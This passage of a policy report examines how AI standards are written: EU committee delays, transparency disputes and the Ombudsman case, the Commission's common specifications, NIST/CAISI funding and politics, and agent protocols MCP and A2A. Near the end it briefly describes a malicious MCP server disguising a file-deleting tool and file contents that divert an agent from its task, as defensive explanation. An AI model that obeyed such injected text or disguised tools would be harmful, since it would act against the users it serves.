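The Commission takes an average of 1.8 years to draft and adopt a request, according to the evaluation that BusinessEurope quotes. The standards bodies then take 3.1 years to write the standard, and assessment and citation take about another year. BusinessEurope wants reform to concentrate on the first and last of these stages. It proposes that the Commission:

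- issue a preliminary request as soon as the main requirements of a planned law are known;
- check that each request is workable, that Europe has the necessary expertise and that the deadlines are realistic;
- have its assessors comment during drafting and answer for their decisions.

BusinessEurope opposes fixed deadlines for the drafting stage, arguing that consensus takes longer to reach on AI than on traditional products. It cites a 2011 estimate that a two-year limit could add €150,000–200,000 to the cost of a standard, nearly all of it paid by industry. CEN and CENELEC have been more willing to change how they draft. They are introducing an online editor that shows all experts edits in real time, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the AI standards.

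The Commission's two stages account for 2.8 of the 5.9 years, so BusinessEurope is right that drafting takes only about half the time. Drafting is still the longest stage, at more than three years. The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new regulation aims to cut the average from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). To reach that target without faster drafting, the Commission would have to shorten its own stages by about two thirds.

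The AI Act has also tested the preliminary request, because JTC 21 worked on the Commission's 2023 request while legislators were still negotiating the law. Amirifar and Collot wrote that this was meant to make the standards available before August 2026, but the first one gained legal effect two months after that. The Commission also had to revise the request in 2025, although BusinessEurope assumes that a law's essential requirements usually change little after an early request. A feasibility check might have helped more. A strict check could have found parts of the request premature, and legislators would then have had to delay the corresponding duties or apply them without standards.

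BusinessEurope also counts the 1,670 standards that the Commission has not cited as €1.67 billion of lost investment, assuming each cost €1 million. This is too high, because the Commission may still cite some of them and companies can use an ordinary standard without citation. Low citation rates also don't show who is at fault, since poor drafts and poor assessment would both produce them.

The October 2026 proposal also includes clearer deadlines and a role for other standards organisations. BusinessEurope had opposed such a role, fearing that requests would go to bodies with weaker consensus procedures. Other parts of industry disagree. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal and expected open-source communities to benefit significantly. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for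 a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), groups representing small firms supported the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation.

### More experts

CEN and CENELEC try to recruit more experts mainly through education and by making it easier to take part. They say that a lack of awareness and knowledge of the system is one of the biggest barriers to participation. CEN is a partner in Edu4Standards, an EU-funded project to improve how universities teach standardisation, and both organisations say national bodies can guide small firms in their own language. CEN and CENELEC (2025) also asked EU legislators to recognise standards organisations in the research programme that begins in 2028. If research grants paid for standards work, universities could supply some of the testing expertise that AI committees lack.

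Training would help a specialist who has never heard of JTC 21 more than one who knows the committee but can't afford the time, which costs roughly €20,000 a year under the middle-case assumptions used earlier. Germany's chambers of commerce name both expertise and funding as continuing challenges (DIHK, 2025), and Orgalim wants incentives for experts to take part. BusinessEurope's main financial request is for a legal basis to compensate copyright holders when the EU makes their standards available. These payments would protect secretariats' income but would not in themselves pay for any expert's time.

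The workload is also growing. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed a Commission programme for the year that contains 43 actions and names AI among its five priorities. Their existing experts will do much of the drafting.

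## The case for opening standards committees to the public

Many critics of the existing system object to private committees writing rules with legal effect on people who cannot see their discussions, though they accept that such committees can write standards for plugs and message formats. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) makes this case most forcefully. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, wants the public to know who writes AI standards and whom they represent. The trade union confederation ETUC, the consumer group ANEC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, have pressed for wider participation. The EESC heard from union and consumer critics in March 2026.

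### The James Elliott ruling

The critics' legal argument rests on a dispute between James Elliott Construction and Irish Asphalt, which supplied the builder with crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin. The building cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell, and the builder sued. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that court could interpret a standard that a private body had written.

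The Court ruled in October 2016 that it could interpret the standard. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and given it legal effect by publishing a reference to it. The standard therefore implemented an EU directive and formed part of EU law. The Court also held that the standard did not bind an Irish judge on how to decide whether the stone met the contract. It did not consider who may attend committee meetings or read their minutes.

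Critics build on the ruling to argue that the EU must make its law openly, because the treaties commit it to the rule of law. They add that the Commission must secure this openness, because the Court has said the Commission plays a "central role" in European standardisation. Corporate Europe Observatory commissioned a lawyer to develop the argument in a paper, which it sent to the Commission in May 2025.

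The argument is weakest when it moves from publishing the finished law to publishing records of its drafting. People must be able to read a rule to follow it, which is why the Court of Justice ordered disclosure in the Public.Resource.Org case, but they don't need the drafting committee's minutes. Publishing the minutes needs a separate justification, namely that people should be able to influence the rules that affect them. EU courts accept this for legislation. In *De Capitani* (2018), the General Court held that the European Parliament could not, as a general rule, withhold working documents from closed negotiations on new laws. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court of Justice has not decided whether similar reasoning applies to standards.

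### Choices about rights

The comparison with legislation is more persuasive for AI standards because they concern fundamental rights. Academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as evidence of compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. Law professor Ho-Dac (2023) found that neither the proposed Act nor the draft standardisation request explained how standards should relate to those rights.

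Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, uses a hiring example to show why setting a fairness standard is partly a political question. Two groups of 100 people apply for jobs, with 50 qualified people in the first group and 20 in the second. A tool that recommends 30 people from each group treats them equally by one measure, but at least ten of its choices from the second group must be unqualified. A tool that recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group, and no one else, treats the groups equally by another measure, but it recommends 40 people from the first and 16 from the second. When groups differ like this, a tool cannot satisfy all the usual definitions of fairness at once, so someone has to choose between them.

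The European draft on bias, prEN 18283, leaves the choice of metrics to the provider, who must identify the groups at risk, justify a metric for each risk and set error tolerances before testing. But the committee still made important decisions itself, such as requiring providers to test their data and the system's output while only recommending that they test the system's effects in the real world. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so there may be no outside auditor to make up for a weak test.

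*Standardised bias?*, an article in a policy journal, describes the dilemma this creates for CEN and CENELEC. They arguably lack the legitimacy to decide such questions themselves, but if they wait for interest groups to agree, they may wait forever, because researchers have not settled how to detect and reduce bias.

Opening the committees would solve only part of this problem, because the provider records its fairness choices in a "bias profile" that the authorities can see but a rejected applicant cannot. Napolitano points to Facebook's job advertising, which equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found discriminatory in 2025 after an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness. In France, women were 93% of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics. The case is good evidence for letting outsiders test AI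 systems, but it is little evidence for the value of committee minutes.

Another remedy is to give committees fewer political choices. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from a federation of consumer organisations, calls for laws that leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. BEUC also wants the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board to check that proposals for product laws do not delegate lawmaking to those bodies. BusinessEurope wants clearer laws too, making this one of the few reforms both camps support. Clearer laws would come too late for standards under the current AI Act.

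### What CEN and CENELEC keep confidential

Under CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations, participants are not to share working documents outside the bodies involved in the work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which aims to make the work easier to follow, warns that confidentiality requirements cover every ongoing project. It refers readers to their national standards body for details.

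A code of conduct also protects participants' identities. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as committing them to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence, which the European Commission quoted to the Ombudsman, applies only when people use meeting information that is missing from the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Many organisations have a similar rule so that people can speak freely. Some participants apparently understand it more broadly, since one from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory, "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee".

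CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts. Their internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, saw an expert defend a comment from a colleague at the same company who belonged to another country's delegation. These two accounts cannot show how often this happens.

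The committee judges consensus by whether any important interest still objects. A chair who does not know whom the speakers represent cannot tell whether an important interest is objecting, or whether seven supporters all represent one company. A list of the speakers' employers and clients would therefore help the committee apply its rule, even if nobody outside the committee read it.

Such a list would also help settle whether most JTC 21 members come from companies and consultancies. Corporate Europe Observatory found that most of the members it could identify did, but a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, whose results are on the closed platform, put other interests in the majority.

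### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, in case 2025/1974/MIK. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, so she could examine the Commission's conduct but not that of CEN and CENELEC, and she cannot impose a remedy. The group asked the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts who write harmonised standards;
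- make consultants declare their interests and clients;
- publish the minutes and working documents of the committees and working groups;
- improve the balance of interests.

The group modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy and new laws.

Part of the dispute concerned the European Commission's statement, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that it was "not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produce or for how they produce it. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025 with *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter containing 13 questions. She wrote that the Commission's position seemed difficult to reconcile with the case law, since *James Elliott* requires the Commission to subject the work to "detailed monitoring".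 She also asked to inspect several documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 and made concessions on responsibility, accepting a central role before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months on their progress and how they had involved small firms and civil society. The Commission conceded almost nothing on confidentiality. Anjinho's letter of April 2026 welcomed the detail about monitoring but said important issues remained. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency.

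Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later. The outcome was better for the Commission than that headline suggests, because Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation.

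Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Her decision does not require the Commission to publish a membership list or adopt the expert-group rules. She supported greater openness as good policy but did not accept the complaint's claim that the Commission had failed in its duties.

### The Commission's defences

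The Commission argued in its defence that uncited standards and their drafting papers are not part of EU law. When it replied, that argument applied to every AI standard. Since October 2026 the argument has no longer applied to the text of EN 18286, though it may still apply to the minutes from the drafting of that standard.

The argument is legally plausible but makes poor policy, because the public gains the right to read a standard only when it is too late to influence it. Bills have no legal effect either, yet parliaments publish them so that people can object in time. The Commission replies that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, which has been open for prEN 18283 since October. That opportunity is real, but commenters cannot see which options the working group rejected, or why.

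The Commission also told Corporate Europe Observatory that the department in charge did not receive JTC 21's agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. However, CEN-CENELEC uploads the minutes to its platform after each meeting, and five officials in the AI Office unit that oversees the Act can open JTC 21's folders there. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to review its refusal but did not, so it remains untested whether the Commission legally "holds" documents that its officials can read on another organisation's platform.

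The Commission objected to applying its expert-group rules to JTC 21 because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Companies that sell AI systems could not make that declaration, and JTC 21 would lose much of its technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to copy the rule word for word. But the rules require the declaration only from people appointed to act independently. Companies and associations can join expert groups openly as interested parties if they sign up to the EU's transparency register. JTC 21 could likewise keep every industry expert and publish their employers' names.

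The Commission's argument that disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests has some force for late drafts, because a company that can read a nearly final text for free may not buy the published one. The argument is much weaker for minutes and has almost no force for a list of employers, which cannot substitute for a standard. The Commission did not estimate the loss and said only that the effect on the business model "would have to be assessed". JTC 21 has already tried being more open. In autumn 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published a dashboard of several dozen projects, a step he called "highly unusual" for a standards committee.

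Data protection, which the Commission raised in January 2025, is a better objection to publishing people's names. In *Bavarian Lager* (2010), the Court of Justice let the Commission withhold some meeting attendees' names because the applicant had not shown why it needed them. Listing only organisations and the number of experts from each would avoid most of this problem.

Publishing full minutes could also make the discussions less useful. An engineer might tell a working group that a common test fails on her employer's product, but not if a customer can read the remark the next day. The committee could protect such remarks by publishing its decisions, the options it rejected and its reasons, without attributing comments to individuals.

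### How openness could be paid for and enforced

The Commission can attach conditions to its requests and grants, although it cannot rewrite the internal rules of private organisations. Its AI request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report on participation, and a future request could require them to publish a list of the experts' employers and clients. The two bodies could refuse, but that would put their role in EU law at risk. The regulation the Commission proposed in October 2026 would also place new duties on them.

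Transparency alone mostly helps groups that have staff to read the documents, so critics also want public money for participation. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. It said its findings were not conclusive because they relied on limited public information and a small number of experts. It proposed making more kinds of civil society group eligible for EU funding and setting up a central hub to support them.

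The EU adopted only part of this programme. The law still reserves regular funding for the four Annex III categories, none of which is specifically for organisations working on equality or digital rights. The Commission has instead used temporary grants to recruit experts from civil society, universities and small firms. Several groups outside the four categories have joined the AI work, including the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies. JTC 21's inclusiveness group, which SBS and ETUC had already started in January 2023, is the closest equivalent to a hub. Its newsletter had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman.

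Paid seats would give such groups a more stable place. At the earlier middle-case estimate of €22,900 a year per expert, three seats in each of JTC 21's five working groups would cost about €344,000 a year, slightly less than ETUC's average annual grant for all fields. Finding 15 people who understand both discrimination law and machine learning would be harder than paying for them.

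## The case for public authorities writing technical rules themselves

Funding seats on a private standards committee would change who sits on it, but the committee would still control the text. Other reformers want governments to employ specialists who can draft technical rules, test AI systems and replace standards that don't protect people enough.

Governments already write the technical rules for some products themselves. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) explains. Carmakers can comment on these standards but do not vote on them.

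A similar arrangement for AI would let officials who answer to an elected government decide, for example, how large a gap in error rates between age groups is acceptable. Courts could review the decision, and anyone could read the rule for free. Drafting would also be the officials' main job, which it seldom is for volunteers.

Public staff could probably add most by testing AI systems. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that competition leads firms to keep much of their knowledge about advanced models secret. Firms also have little reason to pay for tests that mainly benefit the public. A government laboratory can ask developers for access to a model before release. It can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks, which an open committee of volunteers could not handle. The laboratory would be useful even if it never wrote a standard, because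 its staff could tell when a committee's test was too lenient.

### Common specifications in the AI Act

The AI Act already gives the European Commission a limited power to write technical rules, called common specifications. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission must first have requested harmonised standards and met one of these problems:

- none of the European standards bodies accepted the request;
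- they did not deliver the standards by the deadline;
- the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns;
- the standards do not comply with the request.

A further condition is that the Commission has not cited a standard for the same requirements in the Official Journal and does not expect to do so "within a reasonable period", which the Act does not define.

The Commission then informs the committee of national representatives that deals with standardisation, and consults the Act's advisory forum, on which CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have permanent seats. Finally, it puts the text to a vote of the member states, where a majority requires 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population. CEN's formal vote uses almost the same thresholds, but its voters are national standards bodies rather than governments.

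A system that follows a common specification gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements the specification covers, as it would by following a harmonised standard. A provider that departs from the specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Common specifications therefore leave providers less freedom than harmonised standards do, though the headline of MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* goes a little too far in calling them mandatory. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements, it must repeal the specification or the part that overlaps.

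Article 41 explicitly allows the Commission to write technical rules itself when a standard protects rights too weakly, but not once it has cited that standard. Critics of the draft bias standard, prEN 18283, would therefore have to persuade the Commission before it cites the standard. The citation of EN 18286 in October 2026 does not prevent the Commission from acting, because that standard covers a provider's quality management. Article 41 concerns the requirements for high-risk systems themselves, such as data quality, logging and accuracy. It also covers general-purpose models, for which the Commission has so far used a code of practice.

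### Why the Commission has not used the power

JTC 21 missed the European Commission's deadline of August 2025, which satisfied one of the grounds for adopting common specifications. But when the Ombudsman asked about them, the Commission replied in February 2026 that it was "not planning" any at that stage. It said it preferred to support JTC 21's work because the standards process produces specifications that reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It did not argue that the legal conditions were unmet.

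The Commission said it was concerned about the delay and was considering other ways to help providers, such as guidance to fill the gaps, as long as these would be ready when the legal duties began to apply. Officials can issue guidance faster than a common specification, but following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity. The Commission promised to reconsider common specifications if it found the finished standards inadequate, but in practice it did not treat lateness alone as a reason to step in.

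The Commission did not say so, but its capacity may have influenced that choice. For many products it pays outside consultants to assess standards, but for the AI Act it relies on two units of its AI Office and on the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service. It told the Ombudsman that its February 2025 review of the drafts had confirmed that it had the expertise to assess them. The review is weaker evidence that it could write standards, because a dozen officials can notice that a draft is vague without being able to devise the missing test.

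Drafting would not require a large budget. IFP puts the full yearly cost of one technical specialist in the US government at about $350,000. At that rate, twenty drafters would cost $7 million a year, and probably less on European salaries. Finding and keeping twenty suitable people would be harder. The Commission could save effort by starting from JTC 21's drafts, but it would probably need permission from CEN and CENELEC, which hold the rights to exploit those texts.

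### Yeung and Shaw's two tracks

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want the Commission to use common specifications more widely. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their proposal to divide standards between two tracks.

On Track 1, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would continue to write standards that mainly help products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety. Yeung and Shaw think the present system handles these well. Track 2 would be for products and services that affect many groups in different settings, especially where those groups' interests conflict with the provider's or where protecting them is politically controversial. The Commission would preside over an open, participatory process for Track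 2 and issue the result as a common specification. Yeung gives JTC 21's standards for high-risk AI as a good example of work that belongs on Track 2.

The proposal directs public effort to the standards where private committees have the weakest claim to decide, such as those on bias. But many AI standards mix technical and political decisions. Assigning the whole logging standard to one track, for example, would put some decisions on the wrong track. Splitting the standard might work better, with the Commission deciding what people must be able to prove from the log and a technical committee deciding the format. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that someone still has to work out the criteria for choosing a track and the procedures for Track 2.

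The Commission would also need a change in the law to use Track 2 as its first choice, because Article 41 requires it to request standards and wait for the request to fail. The article does not provide the open process that Yeung and Shaw want, since the only outside body it requires the Commission to consult is the advisory forum. The Commission usually publishes draft measures of this kind for four weeks of comment, a third of the time that CEN allows for a public enquiry.

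### Objections to official drafting

KAN, the German workplace-safety commission, criticized common specifications in an October 2024 position paper. According to KAN, the European Commission first linked them to Europe's competitiveness in January 2025, and in May 2025 it proposed including them systematically in EU product law, where previously only individual laws had provided for them. KAN wants the reform to stay "faithful to the proven basic principles" of the system. If every product law contains this fallback, it could gradually become the normal route, particularly when ministers are in a hurry. The conditions in Article 41 guard against this, though the European Commission's October 2026 proposal would change the rules again.

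Industry associations object that public authorities writing technical rules would duplicate the expertise of the standards bodies and cause Europe to diverge from international standards. The Commission partly agrees, and told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". But a government can get that expertise without giving companies a vote, by hiring engineers, borrowing them from universities or questioning firms in public. It can also copy an international standard that fits the law, if it pays for a licence, and World Trade Organization rules already encourage it to use international standards.

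These replies are more convincing for cars than for AI. Crash testing is a mature field, and a regulator can buy the same cars as everyone else. An AI regulator needs the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, and it competes for staff with the companies it examines.

The duty to repeal also means that a firm might spend a year adapting its product to a common specification and then have to adapt it again when the Commission cites a harmonised standard, so some firms would rather wait. The Commission could ease this burden with a long transition period or by keeping the specification close to JTC 21's draft, but staying closer to the draft would make the specification less independent of the committee.

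### Public measurement and private standards in the United States

The United States mostly avoids choosing between officials and committees. NIST works out how to measure a property, and private bodies decide whether to turn the method into a standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) defended NIST's role in a letter to Congress that universities, campaign groups and companies such as Workday also signed. The signatories called NIST a "trusted and impartial leader" in contributing to technical standards and asked Congress to raise its funding for AI.

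Two parts of NIST do most of this work. The Information Technology Laboratory develops ways to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy. CAISI tests American and foreign models for general ability and for dangerous skills in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. It also studies the security of AI agents and writes guidelines for other evaluators, including on how to run automated benchmarks.

According to a presentation by NIST (2026), agreements with frontier laboratories give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. The laboratories waive their terms of service so that CAISI can try to break the models' safeguards, and CAISI shares the results with them in confidence. CAISI also leads a task force of federal agencies on AI and national security. More than 290 organisations have joined NIST's AI consortium.

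NIST's "zero drafts" come closest to official drafting. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full text and offers it to a standards body, whose members can then change it. By March 2026 NIST had published its first two outlines, on methods for testing AI systems and on documenting datasets and models, but not the full drafts. The approach could save volunteers from starting from nothing, and it lets people comment without joining a committee. But NIST cannot make a standards body accept a draft, and it has no equivalent of a common specification if the body produces nothing.

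### NIST's money and staff

NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025). Some took deferred resignation, early retirement or voluntary separation payments, and others were probationary staff whose jobs were cut. NIST said it was still evaluating the effect on its programmes.

The Trump administration then asked Congress to cut NIST's budget for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, by $325 million. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the administration's complaint that NIST had funded curricula advancing "a radical climate agenda". Congress rejected the cut and raised the budget from $1,157 million to $1,847 million. The increase is a misleading measure of NIST's capacity. According to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* of March 2026, $663 million of the new total went to projects that members of Congress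 had chosen, outside NIST's own programmes, and funding for NIST's laboratories fell by $13 million.

The administration proposed another large cut for fiscal year 2027. In their June 2026 update, Gates and Szakal compare that request with the House of Representatives' bill.

| $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857 | 707 | 844 | 729 | 725 |
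| Support for manufacturing | 212 | 37 | 212 | 37 | 212 |
| NIST's buildings | 88 | 88 | 128 | 88 | 88 |
| Projects chosen by Congress | 0 | 0 | 663 | 0 | 275 |
| Total | 1,157 | 832 | 1,847 | 854 | 1,300 |

The House bill would give NIST $446 million more than the administration requested, but NIST's laboratories would get about $4 million less than requested and 14% less than in 2026. The extra money would go to outside projects and a programme that advises small manufacturers. As of June, the Senate still had to produce its own version, and the two chambers would then have to reconcile the bills.

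Funding for AI has fared better than funding for most of NIST's other research. For 2026, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI, including up to $10 million for CAISI. For 2027, the administration requested $73 million, including the cost of 34 new posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The same request would cut quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. The 34 posts equal 8% of those NIST lost in 2025. Testing AI systems also requires statisticians, security specialists and computing staff from the rest of NIST, so a larger AI budget may not make up for losses elsewhere in the agency.

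### What CAISI has and what it might need

Official and unofficial sources give several different figures for CAISI's budget.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most that Congress allocated to CAISI for 2026 |
| $11 million | NIST's baseline for 2026 when it planned the 2027 budget |
| $15 million | IFP's estimate of the money available in 2026 |
| $27 million | The 2027 request, according to the House Science Committee and IFP |
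| $28 million | The same request, according to NIST's budget office |

IFP counts $5 million in addition to the allocation from Congress. This is half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received for 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government IT. The loan was for a narrower purpose than CAISI's present mandate and is not a lasting source of income.

The 2027 figures differ because of a small adjustment. The administration requested an increase of $17.0 million for AI, with $0.947 million for adjustments to the 2026 baseline and $16.053 million to expand CAISI. Adding that increase to a baseline of $10 million gives $27 million. NIST's budget office instead added it to a baseline of $11 million, which gives $28 million. The office probably counted the adjustment twice, although the documents do not confirm this.

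IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. It divided the tasks into four groups and estimated how many staff each would need after speaking to evaluation organisations and looking at similar institutes.

| Group of tasks | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
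| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |

These add up to $52.0 million, or about 150 posts at $350,000 each. IFP then added one support post for every six to ten specialists, 10% for other overheads and, on top of that, 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. These additions would bring the $52.0 million to $74–79 million, which is somewhat below $84 million but close enough to show that the result depends mainly on the number of staff.

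IFP campaigns for more funding and its staffing numbers are judgements, so $84 million is best read as the cost of an ambitious centre. IFP also estimated that a limited version would cost $26 million, which the 2027 request would roughly cover. That version could run basic evaluations and keep a small team in international standards bodies. Even in the larger version, only parts of two groups of tasks concern standards, so most of the missing money is for testing models.

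The UK AI Security Institute already has about the budget that IFP wants for CAISI. ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's yearly budget, which implies about $80 million. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's spending as a share of the total government budget. But the British institute does not write formal standards, which remain BSI's job. It tests models, researches evaluation methods and publishes free testing software for other evaluators. Its example supports public funding for measurement more than it supports having public authorities write standards.

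### Political control of CAISI

Private standards bodies can use a public agency's work only if they trust the results and can read them. Events at CAISI in 2026 put both conditions in doubt.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) refers to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He noted that its public reports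 had warned companies about security flaws in Chinese models.

CAISI's leadership was also unstable. Its director lost his job days after starting in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. NIST's head has since led it on an acting basis. In late September President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

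In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in an article published by ABC News, that by November the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

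Critics quoted in that article fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit technology companies. Others think closer contact with the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, and none of these reports shows that anyone changed a test result. Keeping some results secret is also reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers.

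A general halt to publication is harder to justify on those grounds, because it also covers methods and comparisons that pose little danger. It particularly damages the American model, because a committee cannot put a classified test into a public standard and companies cannot repeat a test they have never seen. If CAISI's methods stay secret, private bodies will have to develop their own or work without them.

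In its AI Action Plan, the White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework, and in March 2026 NIST listed a revised framework among its coming work. An elected government may set an agency's priorities, and the framework is voluntary. But the legal defence in Texas refers to NIST's profile for generative AI, which builds on that framework, so these edits could eventually affect what counts as careful conduct in Texas.

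The Commerce Secretary gave CAISI its present mandate in 2025 and could change it again, so a firmer legal basis would give it some protection. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress could also require CAISI to publish its test methods, except for dangerous details, and give its director a fixed term. The Commission's AI Office is also part of an executive, but the Commission must put a common specification to a vote of 27 governments, and the EU's courts can annul the specification.

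## The case for letting industry protocols come first

Committees and governments usually write a technical text first and then wait for companies to follow it. Many software developers prefer the reverse order, in which a company or open-source community releases a working protocol, others adopt it if they find it useful, and a standards body formalises it later or not at all. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) both developed this way. Both are for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using other software, with little human supervision. MCP connects agents to tools, and A2A connects them to each other.

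### What agents have to agree on

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, which connects systems, from regulatory interoperability, which makes different countries' rules consistent. Agents need technical interoperability in at least five areas.

| Area | MCP (agent to tool) | A2A (agent to agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | JSON-RPC, a simple text format for asking another program to do something | JSON-RPC or either of two alternatives |
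| Discovery | The agent's software asks a server for a list of tools | Each agent publishes a description of itself at a standard web address |
| Identity | The software states its name in each request, and a login can confirm who is asking | The description names the agent, and a signature can confirm who issued it |
| Permission | The login limits access, and applications should ask the user | The description lists the accepted login methods |
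| Logging | Applications should record tool use | Each task has an identifier and a history |

Developers quickly notice a mistake in the message format because the exchange fails. Gaps in permissions or logging are harder to notice, because the exchange can succeed even if nobody approved it or can reconstruct it later.

### A tool call in MCP

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to delete old drafts from the company's file store. The assistant contains a client, which exchanges messages with the file store's server.

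Until July 2026, the client and server began with a handshake that opened a session, and the client then had to send its later requests to the same machine. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the client now sends its protocol version, name and abilities with every request, so any of the server's machines can answer. The client chooses the name it sends, so a server that needs to verify the client's identity must also require a login.

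The client next requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts, and the model uses the descriptions to choose a tool. Safety depends on the protocol here because a badly written or malicious server could present a tool that deletes files as one that only reads them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, requires clients to distrust a server's notes on how its tools behave unless they trust the server. Each application has to decide which servers to trust.

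To make the call, the client sends the chosen tool's name and the inputs. The server must check the inputs and control access. It can also reply that it needs more information, such as confirmation that the user wants to delete three files, and the client then repeats the call with the answer. Servers may now send such questions only while handling a request, so users should not receive prompts unrelated to anything they or their agents started.

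Finally, the server returns the result, and the model reads it. The result can be dangerous if a file contains text that diverts the agent from its task. The specification recommends that clients check results before passing them to the model and keep a log for audits.

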